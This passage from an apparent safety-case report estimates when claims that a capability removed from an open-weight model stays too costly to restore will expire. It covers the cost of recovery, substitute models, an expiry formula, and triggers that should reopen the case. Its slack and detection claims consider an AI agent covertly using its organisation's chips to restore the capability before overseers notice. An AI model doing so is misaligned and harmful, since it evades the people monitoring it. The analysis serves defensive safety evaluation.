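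AI agents could remove a lone individual's main obstacle, which is lack of skill. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and fine-tuning a model with standard tools is a task of that kind. Marosi and Antal used Claude, Gemini and Codex to help with their training code, and Maiwald and colleagues also used language models for coding, but these were experts who could check the results. A developer who relies on attackers' lack of skill should therefore test whether novices with a current agent can complete a recovery. If they can, that part of the claim is no longer true, regardless of chip prices.

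A cost claim may first become false because another developer releases a model that has the removed capability. Reacquiring the capability can't cost more than getting it from such a model. Maiwald and colleagues warn that, without better safeguards, open models might keep widening access to the potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier models a few months after the frontier models come out. If a developer published a filtered model as capable as the best closed ones, an unfiltered substitute might therefore be available to download within months. A filtered model that only matched existing open models might not delay access at all. The delay would be longer if the developers of those open models also filtered their data.

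Once a substitute is available, the filtered model adds little danger. But if someone finds a cheap way to restore the removed capability while no substitute exists, the filtered model becomes the easiest source of that capability.

### Calculating the expiry date

Suppose that the cost starts at C₀, the limit is B, and the cost falls by a factor *d* each year. After *t* years the cost is C₀/d^t, and the claim is true for

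T = ln(C₀/B) / ln(d) years.

If the cost starts at 100 times the attacker's budget and falls threefold a year, the claim lasts ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the claim lasts two years. The effects of separate causes multiply, so a 1.5-fold fall in chip prices and a twofold gain from better methods give a threefold fall in cost. If attackers' budgets grow, the developer should multiply *d* by their yearly growth factor.

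A tenfold safety margin for attacks that testers have missed means treating a cost of 100 times the budget as only 10 times the budget, which shortens the 4.2 years to 2.1.

The formula also works for the slack and detection claims if C₀ and B are in chip-hours. A lower rental price does not affect these two claims, because an agent uses its organisation's chips and the available time does not depend on rent. Faster chips and better methods shorten all three periods. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical model, which takes $180,000 or 45,000 chip-hours to restore.

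| Claim | Limit | Cost divided by limit | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: a novice with $30,000 | $30,000 | 6 | 1.6 years | 9 months |
| Slack: 10,000 chips, 1% unexplained, storage wiped weekly | 16,800 chip-hours | 2.7 | 11 months | 5 months |
| Detection: 256 chips, two days to detect and respond | 12,288 chip-hours | 3.7 | 14 months | 7 months |

With a tenfold margin, all three claims would be false on the day of release. The rates of decline are illustrations, and a developer would have to justify the one it used. It could do this by repeating the same recovery every few months with the best methods available and recording how the cost changes.

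### Events that should reopen the case

Because some changes come suddenly, a developer needs a list of events that trigger a new review before the expiry date.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a cheaper attack on a similar model | The minimum cost and the safety margin |
| A collection of suitable training data leaks or appears online | The price of data, which may fall to almost nothing |
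| Someone releases an unfiltered model of similar ability | The outside option |
| Someone shares a restored copy, or a weight change that restores the capability | Whether later users still have to pay anything |
| The developer trains the model further, even on harmless data | The whole recovery measurement, on the new weights |
| Novices restore a harmless test capability with the help of an AI agent | Any limit that depends on attackers' skill |
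| Chip rents fall below the price in the safety case | The budget claim |
| An organisation gives its agents more chips, storage or documents | The slack claim and the time available for detection |

If a developer serves a model without publishing the weights, it can restrict access after such an event while it repeats the tests. But it can't recall published weights, and people may still be using the model when the claim expires. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to estimate in its safety case the risk after the expiry date as well as before it.
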